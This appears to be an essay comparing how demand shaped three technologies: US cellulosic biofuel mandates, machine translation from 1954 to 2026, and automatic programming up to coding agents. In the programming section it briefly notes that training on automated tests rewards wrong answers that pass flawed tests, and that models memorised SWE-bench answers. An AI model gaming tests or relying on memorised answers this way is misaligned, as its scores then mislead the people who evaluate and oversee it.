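The table compares actual production with the volumes set by law and EPA's reduced requirements, both taken from the Congressional Research Service. Most of the production figures come from EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025), a draft analysis of later rules. Figures for some earlier years come from *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*, a table from the Department of Energy's Alternative Fuels Data Center. All volumes are in millions of gallons, adjusted to the energy content of ethanol.

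| Year | 2007 law | EPA requirement | Actual, all cellulosic | Actual, liquid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 | 0.8 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 | under 1 (October to December) |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 190 | 4 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 251 | 12 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 | 11 |
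| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 414 | 11 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 505 | 2 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 563 | 1 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 663 | 1 |
| 2023 | none | 840 | 773 | 1 |
| 2024 | none | 1,010 | 1,014 | 43 |

EPA's requirements look more accurate than they were because the agency set or revised several of them, including those for 2013, 2014, 2021 and 2024, after the year had ended. In 2022, total production was about 4 percent of what Congress had called for that year in its 2007 law, and liquid fuel production was roughly one gallon for every 16,000 gallons Congress had called for.

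The difference between the last two columns is biogas. Waste rotting in landfills gives off methane, which operators can clean, compress and sell as fuel for trucks and buses that run on natural gas. In July 2014 EPA ruled that this fuel could count as cellulosic. *2014 Cellulosic Biofuel Production*, which the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, compiled from EPA data, shows that the country generated 5,404 cellulosic credits in July and about 3.5 million in August. All but 5,532 of the August credits came from biogas.

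Nobody had made a breakthrough that month. As EPA (2014) noted in the rule, biogas fuel was already earning credits in significant volumes in another category. Biogas met the legal definition, and the industry grew a great deal afterwards. But that growth does not show that anyone could turn stalks or wood into affordable liquid fuel, which was the hard capability.

The jump in liquid fuel in 2024 doesn't either. It came from maize distilleries. Kernels contain some fibre, and a distillery can ferment part of it alongside the starch with little extra processing. The difficulty was proving how much of the ethanol came from the fibre, and in 2022 EPA issued guidance on how to measure this.

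### What happened to the plants

The processes at the early plants mostly did not work. Range Fuels built a plant in Georgia to turn wood chips into gas and then into alcohol, with a federal grant of up to $76 million and an $80 million loan guarantee. The plant closed in 2011 after producing some methanol and a single batch of ethanol. In 2009, EPA expected another company, Cello Energy, to supply 70 million of the 100 million gallons due in 2010. Also in 2009, a jury found that Cello had deceived an investor about its technology.

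In 2012, KiOR opened a plant in Mississippi that used heat and a catalyst to turn pine into oil, which the company could refine into gasoline and diesel. The plant kept breaking down and produced much less fuel from each ton of wood than planned. KiOR stopped production in early 2014 and went bankrupt that November. In Florida, INEOS Bio turned plant waste into gas and fed it to bacteria that make ethanol. Traces of hydrogen cyanide in the gas poisoned the bacteria, and the company put the plant up for sale in 2016.

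Three larger plants opened in 2014 and 2015, all designed to ferment maize stalks and other crop residues. The Spanish company Abengoa opened one in Kansas with a capacity of 25 million gallons a year. It closed the plant in December 2015, when the parent company was close to insolvency, largely because of debts from its other businesses. DuPont opened a 30-million-gallon plant in Iowa in 2015 and gave it up two years later, after merging with Dow. The German company Verbio bought it and now uses it to make biogas from stalks.

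POET-DSM, a joint venture between an American ethanol producer and a Dutch enzyme maker, opened the third plant, also in Iowa, with a capacity of at least 20 million gallons. The company spent years trying to fix the step that breaks the stalks open. Dirt in the bales wore out machinery across the industry. In 2017 POET-DSM announced that it had solved the main problem, but it halted commercial production in 2019 and blamed the EPA's handling of the law.

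Enzymes raised costs at all three plants. In 2010 the leading supplier, Novozymes, put the cost of its newest product at about 50 cents per gallon of ethanol, many times what a maize distillery pays for enzymes. No major plant is known to have closed because of enzymes alone.

Money, corporate strategy and politics contributed to the last three closures, so they were not purely technical failures. But the plants had also been producing far less than their owners had promised. In 2017, the best year before kernel fibre took off, American suppliers sold 12 million gallons of liquid cellulosic fuel from all sources. The DuPont and POET-DSM plants alone had the capacity to make about 50 million.

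### A court rules on wishful forecasting

EPA's projection set the legal requirement, so refiners had to pay when it was too high. The agency predicted several million gallons a year for 2010 and 2011, and producers made none. It projected 8.65 million gallons for 2012, and the American Petroleum Institute sued.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the oil industry on this point in January 2013. EPA had said it was balancing the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry". *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Williams, 2013) held that EPA had let "the wish be father to the thought". Congress had asked for a prediction of what would actually happen, so the agency had to be neutral and aim for accuracy.

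Williams summarised the policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." He distinguished it from cases in which courts had let regulators set standards that depended on future technology. In those cases the government put pressure on companies that could develop the technology, such as diesel engine makers, but here it put pressure on refiners, who could do almost nothing to help cellulosic producers succeed.

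The court upheld EPA's refusal to lower the wider requirement for advanced biofuels, which refiners could also meet with biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol. Williams saw no great obstacle to making more of those fuels. Any shortage seemed to him to come from the lack of a market, and he expected continued pressure to fix that. He was largely right about diesel. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2016) reports that by 2015 American producers were making 1.5 billion gallons of biomass-based diesel against a target of 1 billion. As with medicines, a larger market led companies to produce more of what they already knew how to make.

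Forecasters who were not trying to promote the industry also got cellulosic fuel wrong. The government's energy statisticians projected 5 million gallons for 2010 and 3.9 million for 2011. They assumed that a new commercial plant would run at 25 percent of capacity in its first year, while EPA relied more on the start dates that owners gave, but both agencies counted plants that produced nothing.

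EPA kept overshooting after the ruling. By its own later review, it overestimated liquid cellulosic fuel in eight of the nine years between 2015 and 2024 for which it made a projection in advance. For 2016 it projected 23 million gallons, and producers delivered 4 million. In 2018 it began to treat companies with a record of commercial production separately from those still trying to achieve it, and the overestimates continued. (The pandemic explains some of the miss in 2020.)

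### Was the guarantee believable?

A defender of the demand inference can reply that demand was weaker than the law made it look. A fuel plant takes years to build and longer to pay off, so investors had to believe that the policy would last. GAO's experts said that investors did not consider the policy reliable and discounted its benefits. A tax credit worth up to $1.01 a gallon kept expiring and coming back. EPA cut the cellulosic requirement every year from 2010 to 2022 because there were too few plants, and the cuts gave investors another reason not to build any. Then oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, just as the three largest plants were starting up.

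Cars could also use only so much ethanol. Most gasoline contains 10 percent ethanol, and maize already supplied nearly all of that. If most of the 16 billion gallons had been ethanol, drivers would have needed blends with more ethanol, and many would have needed different cars. This limit casts doubt on the later targets, but it hardly explains why producers could not sell more than 12 million gallons in a year.

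The main problem with the reply is that producers made nothing in 2010 and 2011 and almost nothing in 2012 and 2013, when oil was expensive. Range Fuels and KiOR both stopped production before the oil price collapsed. The law also gave producers some protection against cheap oil, because the price of a waiver credit rose when gasoline prices fell, from 42 cents in 2013 to $2.00 in 2017. And the waivers reduced the requirement only to what EPA expected producers to make, usually more than they made, so a company with liquid fuel to sell could find buyers.

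Biogas is a useful comparison because its producers earned the same credits under the same law and faced the same political doubts. Their output grew from 33 million gallons in 2014 to 971 million in 2024, so investors evidently trusted the guarantee enough to pay for a technology that worked. The comparison is imperfect because biogas projects are cheaper and many landfills were already collecting the gas. Spending hundreds of millions of dollars on an untried plant requires more confidence in the policy than adding equipment at a landfill.

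Doubts about the policy probably did the most harm by discouraging second and third attempts. Builders usually learn from a first plant how to make the next one cheaper, but hardly anyone built a second. A firmer guarantee might have funded that learning, though nobody can know whether costs would have fallen far enough. The doubts explain much less of why the first plants ran so badly. The guarantee attracted money and got plants built, so the early steps of the demand inference held, and the effort failed mainly because of the technical barrier.

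### The targets in 2026

The volumes Congress wrote into the law ended in 2022, and EPA now sets them. Its latest rule, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), cut the 2025 cellulosic requirement from 1.38 billion gallons to 1.21 billion and set 1.36 billion for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027. In the rule, EPA also conceded that the volumes Congress set in 2007 were "perhaps overly optimistic". Refiners are still fighting the programme in court, and in May 2026 their trade group challenged the new rule in American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers' *Petition for Review* (2026).

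Nearly all of the new volume is biogas, and most of the rest is ethanol from kernel fibre. In its 2025 draft analysis, EPA projected no other cellulosic fuel through 2030. Several companies were developing plants to make gasoline, diesel or jet fuel from wood and household waste, but none of those plants had earned a credit for liquid cellulosic fuel since March 2019.

Biogas producers, by contrast, could now supply more than the available trucks and buses can use. Biogas earns credits only when vehicles burn it, and EPA believes that nearly all eligible natural gas vehicles already use it.

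## Machine translation: about sixty years from first demonstration to everyday use

Machine translation arrived roughly half a century later than its promoters had expected. IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a translating computer in New York in January 1954. In 2016 Google reported that more than 500 million people used its translation service. Governments funded the early research because they badly wanted machine translation, but much of what finally made it work came from people working on other problems.

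### Who wanted it

In the early Cold War, American military and intelligence services wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing, and few Americans could read Russian. In 1949, the mathematician Warren Weaver sent some 200 acquaintances a memorandum proposing the use of computers for translation. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation later funded research on the idea.

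Funding for machine translation grew quickly in the 1950s. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that in 1952 the world had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in the field and spent little more than $10,000 a year. He estimated that by 1958 there were 200 to 250 researchers and annual spending was $3 million. The Soviet Union was investing too, and a conference in Moscow that year drew 347 people from 79 institutions.

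Trade and international government later added to the demand. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, worked in four official languages and in the 1960s used a computer to look up technical terms for its translators. Canada needed its federal documents in English and French, and exporters needed manuals in their customers' languages.

### Sixty sentences and six rules

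The 1954 demonstration was tiny. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the system had 250 dictionary entries, six rules and a little over sixty Russian sentences, mostly about chemistry. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences, and the computer printed English such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content."

Each dictionary entry was a word, a stem or an ending, with at most two English translations and some numerical tags that triggered the rules. For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*, with the words in the opposite order. A tag on *mayor* made the computer look back for a matching tag on *gyeneral* and then print the two words in reverse. Other rules chose between two translations by checking a neighbouring word.

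The designers had picked sentences that these rules could handle. None was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Hutchins judges that the system could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that the researchers had written the entries for the other sentences specially for the event. The demonstration was therefore very weak evidence of how well the system would translate ordinary text.

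The forecasts were much bolder. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that translation by computer in important fields and several languages might be an accomplished fact "five, perhaps three, years hence". He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. On the front page of the New York Times, Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words or languages. (Dostert was more careful about the demonstration itself, which he compared to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk.)

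Dostert had also wanted to attract funding, and he succeeded. The CIA provided about $400,000 over three years through the National Science Foundation, and nearly $1.5 million after that. Within months, the enlarged Georgetown team had examined and abandoned the demonstration's coding scheme.

### The box was in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, had held the field's first research post, at MIT from 1951, and had organised its first conference. By 1960 he thought his colleagues were chasing an illusion. He set out why in an appendix to his survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, using a short story about a boy who searches for his toy box and at last finds it. The story turns on one sentence:

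> The box was in the pen.

"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, so a French translator has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. When a sentence says that a toy box is in the pen, any reader of English chooses the playpen without noticing that there was a choice. The reader relies on knowing roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, because the grammar allows either meaning.

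Weaver had suggested that a computer could settle such cases by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel answered that the surrounding words are enough only for someone who already understands them. Colleagues usually replied that one could give the machine the missing knowledge. He objected that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

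Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occurred, and he thought they might be rare in scientific papers. But if they occurred at all, someone would have to check the output, so the translation would not be fully automatic.

He also explained why progress looked better than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions if most of its words had two or more translations. A program that settled all but four words, with three translations left for each, would cut the number to 3^4, or 81. Most of the effort would still lie ahead, because those four words are the hard ones. He expected the last 20 percent of the task to take many times the effort of the first 80 percent, and thought a few percent would always stay out of reach.

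### ALPAC counts the translators

In October 1963 the agencies paying for the research asked for an independent review. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) examined machine output and how much translation people needed.

The output was poor. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown team tried to produce useful translations but needed people to correct them, which made the process slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. ALPAC printed samples from four systems. One, from an article on space biology, referred to "cages of different fabrics in culture" because the Russian words for cells and tissues can also mean cages and fabrics. In a test on physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine translations scored 29 percent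 lower on comprehension and read 21 percent more slowly than readers of human translations. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 words for corrected machine translations. It could have hired contractors for $33 or used a government service that charged $16 and did better work.

ALPAC found surprisingly little unmet demand for translation. The federal employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. ALPAC found no intelligence organisation that was asking for more money for human translation, and it heard that analysts could not have read more translations than they already received. The translation industry had fewer than 5,000 workers, and the government spent about $13 million a year on translation.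 Over ten years, it had spent about $20 million on research into machine translation and related subjects.

ALPAC concluded, "There is no emergency in the field of translation." Agencies had been willing to fund machine translation research, but they were not short of translations at the prices they were paying.

The committee missed the demand for translation that costs almost nothing. It had noticed that requests for one free translation programme were five times what the programme could supply, but dismissed them because "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". That was a fair reason not to call it a shortage, but it also described the later market well. By 2016 Google was translating more than 100 billion words a day, most of which nobody would have paid a person to translate. Hutchins (1996) makes a related criticism in *ALPAC*, that the committee looked only at the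 American government's need for translation from Russian and ignored commerce and other languages.

### After the money went

Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, but he also thinks people exaggerate its effect. Georgetown had received no funding after 1963, and the projects at Harvard and the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended before the report came out. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. In 1971 the Air Force was still paying for a *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* by Texas's Linguistic Research Center. ALPAC wanted less money spent on practical translation, but its chairman recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on basic research into computers and language.

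Funding cuts probably delayed machine translation somewhat, but the record outside the United States suggests that they were not the main reason it arrived late. The European Community ran a large research programme, Eurotra, from 1982 to 1992, but it produced no system that the Community's translators could use. Japanese companies and government laboratories also invested heavily in the 1980s. Their systems, like most at the time, relied on rules that linguists wrote by hand, and each new rule could interfere with the old ones.

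Early machine translation systems found buyers where people would accept rough output or where the language was very restricted. In 1970 the US Air Force adopted Systran, developed by a former member of the Georgetown project, and in 1976 the European Commission bought a version. From 1977 a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins, which use few words and repeat the same phrases.

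### Learning from translations

The way past the barrier was to stop writing the rules by hand. Around 1990 Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and colleagues at IBM trained a computer on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, their system looked for the English sentence *e* with the largest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first term is the probability that someone would write that English sentence, which favours fluent English. The second is the probability that a translator would turn it into the French sentence, which favours the right meaning.

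The system estimated the second term by counting. If "the house" is paired with *la maison* and "the car" with *la voiture*, *la* appears both times that "the" does, so the system raises the probability that they match. That leaves *maison* for "house" and *voiture* for "car". By 1993 the IBM team was repeating this over about 1.8 million sentence pairs.

Later researchers translated short phrases instead of single words and collected far more text, including the proceedings of the European Parliament. In 2002 another IBM team introduced BLEU, an automatic score of how closely a machine's output matches human translations. BLEU was crude but let researchers test an idea in hours, while Alzheimer's researchers had to wait years for a trial. Google launched its statistical service in 2006. These systems gave readers the gist of many texts, but they considered only a few words at a time and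 had no good way to tell when "pen" meant a playpen.

Neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of numbers, could take the whole sentence into account. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one on 12 million pairs of English and French sentences, and it slightly beat a standard phrase-based system. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which lets a network give more weight to the source words relevant to the next word of the translation. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016 and reported about 60 percent fewer errors than its old system made on a test of simple, isolated sentences. In 2017 other Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, and tested it mainly on translation.

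Large language models are transformers that learn to predict text of all kinds, and their developers do not train them mainly to translate. They pick up facts about boxes and playpens from what people have written, and they can apply those facts to sentences they have not seen. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs such knowledge, but nobody had to write the encyclopedia by hand. (Current models handle his example easily, though it is so famous that it is no longer much of a test.)

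### Who paid for the breakthrough

Demand for translation led funders to pay for some of this work. The US defence research agency DARPA funded IBM's statistical work in the early 1990s, and after 2001 it spent heavily on translating Arabic and Chinese. Google and Microsoft hired large teams. The texts that made statistical translation possible came from the Canadian and European parliaments, which had paid human translators for decades without any intention of training computers.

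But researchers borrowed most of the other ingredients:

- **Computers.** ALPAC found that the industry had developed its machines with its own money, and that work on translation had played "a distinctly minor role".
- **Statistical methods.** IBM's team came from speech recognition, where it had already used the same kind of probability model.
- **Text.** The web supplied enormous amounts of writing, and companies such as Google had already collected it for their search engines.
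- **Neural networks.** The chips that made it practical to train them came from video games, and their revival around 2012 owed most to results in speech and image recognition.
- **Large language models.** Investors paid for these because they expected them to do many kinds of work, including programming.

Researchers working on translation also invented attention and the transformer, which the rest of AI then adopted. No one can divide the credit precisely, but it is hard to see how the translation budgets of the 1960s, even ten times larger, could have bought cheap computing, the web and modern neural networks. Demand kept people working on the problem and helped them exploit each advance quickly, but advances in other fields largely determined when the capability arrived.

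Victor Yngve, who led the machine translation work at MIT, told ALPAC that if fully automatic translation proved possible, rapid advances in computer technology would make it economical.

### Quality in 2025 and 2026

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the report on the field's main annual competition, is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". The organisers deliberately chose harder texts the next year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, with people judging the output for about half of the 30 language pairs. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs.

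Machines had therefore matched or beaten the hired translators in most of the languages tested, but not necessarily the best human translators. Literary texts were the easiest category, but the English text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported an earlier interview in which Bar-Hillel had given up hope that any machine could acceptably translate a real work of literature, and the competition did not test that. Speech was hardest, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

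Translation quality has become difficult to judge. One system had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it well below the leaders. Human judges also disagree with each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks agreement among human judges was fairly low, and language models agreed with the judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other.

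Progress continued in 2026. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several translations of each passage and then compare them in pairs to choose the best. On the previous year's test, this worked clearly better than scoring each translation separately.

Machine translation remains much weaker for languages with little written text, because systems have less to learn from. Research now covers some 1,600 of the roughly 7,000 spoken languages, though covering a language does not mean translating it well. Projects such as *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), on a language of the Amazon, are building the necessary collections of text. One paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* found that the usual choice of test languages makes language models look better at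 translating languages with little text than they are.

In medicine and law, even rare errors matter. In 2021 Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate preserved the meaning of 94 percent of emergency-room instructions in Spanish but only 55 percent in Armenian. Newer models are better, but their output still needs checking. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts. Bar-Hillel warned in 1960 about translations that were fluent but sometimes wrong, calling them low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". Readers who can't understand the original can't easily notice such errors, and today's systems are far more fluent than any he saw.

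The arrival date therefore depends on the target. ALPAC described the original goal as English "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist". Machine translation of scientific Russian has been useful for getting the gist since the 2000s, but it came close to that goal only in the 2020s. It would be rash to say that the capability has arrived for a medical leaflet translated into Armenian that nobody checks.

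### "Not soon" and "never"

ALPAC said in 1966 that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect" and that a sudden breakthrough was very unlikely, which was right for decades. The committee did not say machine translation was impossible, and it quoted Yngve's view that fully automatic translation would be feasible and economical "some day". Yngve, whose forecast has held up best of any from the period, added that the field lacked basic knowledge and that nobody could say how long it would take to get it.

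Bar-Hillel advised people to build tools for human translators because high-quality automatic translation would not come in the foreseeable future. This advice was as sound as ALPAC's and came six years earlier. But he was wrong to claim that such translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", and that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen". He had shown that the methods of his day could not supply knowledge of the world, and he treated this as a limit on all methods.

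Elsewhere in the survey he came close to a solution, writing that machines would never translate consistently well unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". He did not pursue the idea, and he also warned his colleagues in the survey against expecting too much from statistics.

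## Automatic programming: decades of promises, then coding agents

Automatic programming means having a computer write programs from a description of what they should do. Businesses and governments have wanted it since the 1950s, and for decades researchers promised it and delivered less. Then AI systems went from completing short functions in 2021 to rewriting a program of half a million lines in 2026. Of the six cases, this one best supports the demand inference.

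Programmers were expensive from the start. John Backus, who led the team that developed FORTRAN, IBM's programming language, recalled that in 1954 a computing centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. In the mid-1980s, Japanese officials forecast that Japan would be short 600,000 programmers by 1990. *Cognition*, Yuan and Chen's 2026 profile of a company that makes a coding agent, cites a projection that demand for software engineers will grow by 17 percent from 2023 to 2033, compared with 4 percent for all occupations.

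### What the term meant at each stage

In the 1940s, programmers punched holes in paper tape, and "automatic programming" meant typing a short code such as CLA and letting the computer punch the right holes. Parnas (1985) recounted this in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, a set of essays he submitted when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on missile defence. He concluded that the term "always has been a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time.

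FORTRAN fits his description. A programmer wrote something close to a mathematical formula, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine instructions. IBM wrote in its 1954 proposal that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Customers cared most about whether compiled programs would run nearly as fast as handwritten ones, and the compiler IBM delivered in 1957 met that requirement. Within about a year, many computing centres used it for most of their work. So automatic programming in the 1950s sense arrived quickly, in response to strong demand. Programmers still had to debug their programs, and the need for programmers did not fall, because cheaper programming made many more programs worth writing.

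Researchers then aimed higher. According to *Automatic Programming, Specification, and Implementation*, Robert Balzer, who worked in the field for many years, wanted to automate every step from stating a problem to writing and checking a specification to producing the finished program.

One approach was to derive programs from logic. Someone who wants a sorting program can write the requirement as a theorem:

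*For every list x there is a list y such that y is in order and y contains exactly the items in x.*

Consider the theorem that for every list x there is a list y with the same elements in sorted order. If a computer proves this by showing how to construct y, the proof contains a sorting program. In 1969 Cordell Green used a theorem prover to produce programs this way, including one that sorted a list. The programs were correct by construction, but they stayed small.

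Companies had more commercial success with fourth-generation languages, which spread in the late 1970s and 1980s. A user described the report or database screen she wanted, and the system worked out how to produce it. The consultant James Martin promoted these languages in *Application Development Without Programmers*. In 1981, a British company began selling a program generator called The Last One, on the theory that nobody would need to buy another program. These tools worked well for reports and data entry because such programs resemble one another, but anyone who needed something unusual still had to hire a programmer.

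### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, converse, translate and help write their own software from a statement of the problem. The planners chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof, and they designed hardware to run that search on many processors at once.

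The researchers built an operating system, new programming languages and parallel computers with up to 512 processors. They also trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists. By 1992 the project had spent more than ¥50 billion, about $400 million at the time, and the ministry offered its software free to anyone, but few companies wanted it. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that the special hardware offered little advantage, and the project's researchers still wrote their programs by hand.

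Defenders described the project as basic research, and it did reasonably well by that standard. But it failed to make computers program themselves, even though it had government funding and a deadline, and programmers were in short supply.

### Why specification and search were so hard

If someone writes the sorting theorem but forgets to require that y contain the items in x, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, since an empty list is in order. Even this one-line specification is easy to get wrong. A payroll system must handle an employee who changes jobs in the middle of a month, moves abroad or owes the company money. Writing down all those cases precisely enough for a machine is most of the work of writing the program. People normally leave many of them out and rely on a programmer who knows something about accounting.

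Even with a perfect specification, the computer still has to find a program that meets it. If a program takes 20 steps and there are 10 choices at each, there are 10^20 possible programs. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time, and useful programs have thousands. No plausible amount of spending on hardware would have made it practical to test every possible program of that length.

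Researchers found ways to narrow the search, and some of these methods reached customers. Since 2013, Microsoft Excel has been able to infer a short program, such as one that extracts surnames from a column of full names, from one or two examples. This works because the program is tiny and the user can see at once whether the results are right.

### Public code, language models and tests

By the 2010s programmers had published a huge amount of code, much of it on the website GitHub, so that others could use and improve it. In 2021 OpenAI trained a language model called Codex on Python code from 54 million public GitHub repositories (collections of project files). It then gave Codex 164 short programming problems, each with tests to check the answer. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems on a single attempt, while the general-purpose GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem,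 Codex produced at least one program that passed the tests for 70.2 percent of the problems.

Training on public code eased the specification problem because models learned what programmers usually take for granted. Someone who asks for a login page doesn't need to say that the password should be hidden as the user types, because nearly every login page in the training data hides it.

It also made the search much shorter. In the 20-step example, suppose a model picks the right choice 90 percent of the time at each step. It gets all 20 right with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If a test can recognise the right answer, the model needs around eight attempts on average. This still doesn't work for longer programs, since the chance of getting 200 steps right is less than one in a billion. But if the model can run a reliable test after every 20 steps and fix its mistakes before going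 on, it needs about eight attempts for each of ten stages, or roughly 80. Coding agents work in a similar way when they write some code, run it, read the error messages and try again.

Developers also began using tests to train the models. The model attempts a task several times, the developer runs the tests on each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. No person has to grade the attempts, and a test often takes seconds, so a laboratory can run millions of them. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed how much this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, could improve reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described using it on mathematics and code.

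Automatic checking has a weakness, which is that training rewards whatever passes the test, including wrong answers that the test fails to catch.

### How a leading coding benchmark wore out

SWE-bench, released in 2023, was the first widely used measure of whether models could do real maintenance work. Each problem came from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model received the project's files and a description of a fault, and its fix had to pass tests it could not see. The best model in the original paper solved about 2 percent of the problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner set of 500 problems. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped screen them, and three people checked each problem.

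By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent, and OpenAI stopped reporting results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first came from an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes that used any other name.

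The models' training data also included some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce specific fixes or problem descriptions from memory, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible.

The flawed tests lowered models' scores, while memorised answers raised them. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were defective. A model that had never seen the answers and failed all of those problems could score at most about 84 percent, so the leading score had little room left to rise without memorised answers.

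### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code can pass every test and still cause problems for the people who maintain it. In June 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposed the stricter standard that a project's maintainer would merge the change, meaning accept it into the official version. Lu, Pan and their colleagues work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin.

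Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) made the tasks larger and the grading harsher. More than 20 experienced open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task, drawing on projects they maintain. They wrote detailed criteria for correctness and design, and marked some as blocking. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets. Some criteria cover requirements that are not in the instructions. For example, if the request describes a fault in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same fault, a good solution fixes both.

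Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3 percent. The score gives partial credit, so it is not the percentage of a model's changes that maintainers would merge. Cognition concludes that models still struggle to infer what users want and to foresee the long-term effects of a change.

Agents do better on some very hard problems with a measurable goal. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark for which researchers at Berkeley took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write code that beat the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48.

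### Rewriting Bun and the Copilot runtime

The most impressive results on working software come from ports, in which programmers translate an existing program into another language. Managers used to dread ports. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite a team expects to take nine months can take more than two years because colleagues keep adding features to the old version.

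Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that people download over 22 million times a month. Bun was written in the language Zig and suffered from the kind of crashes and memory leaks that another language, Rust, largely prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he ported it to Rust in May with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them.

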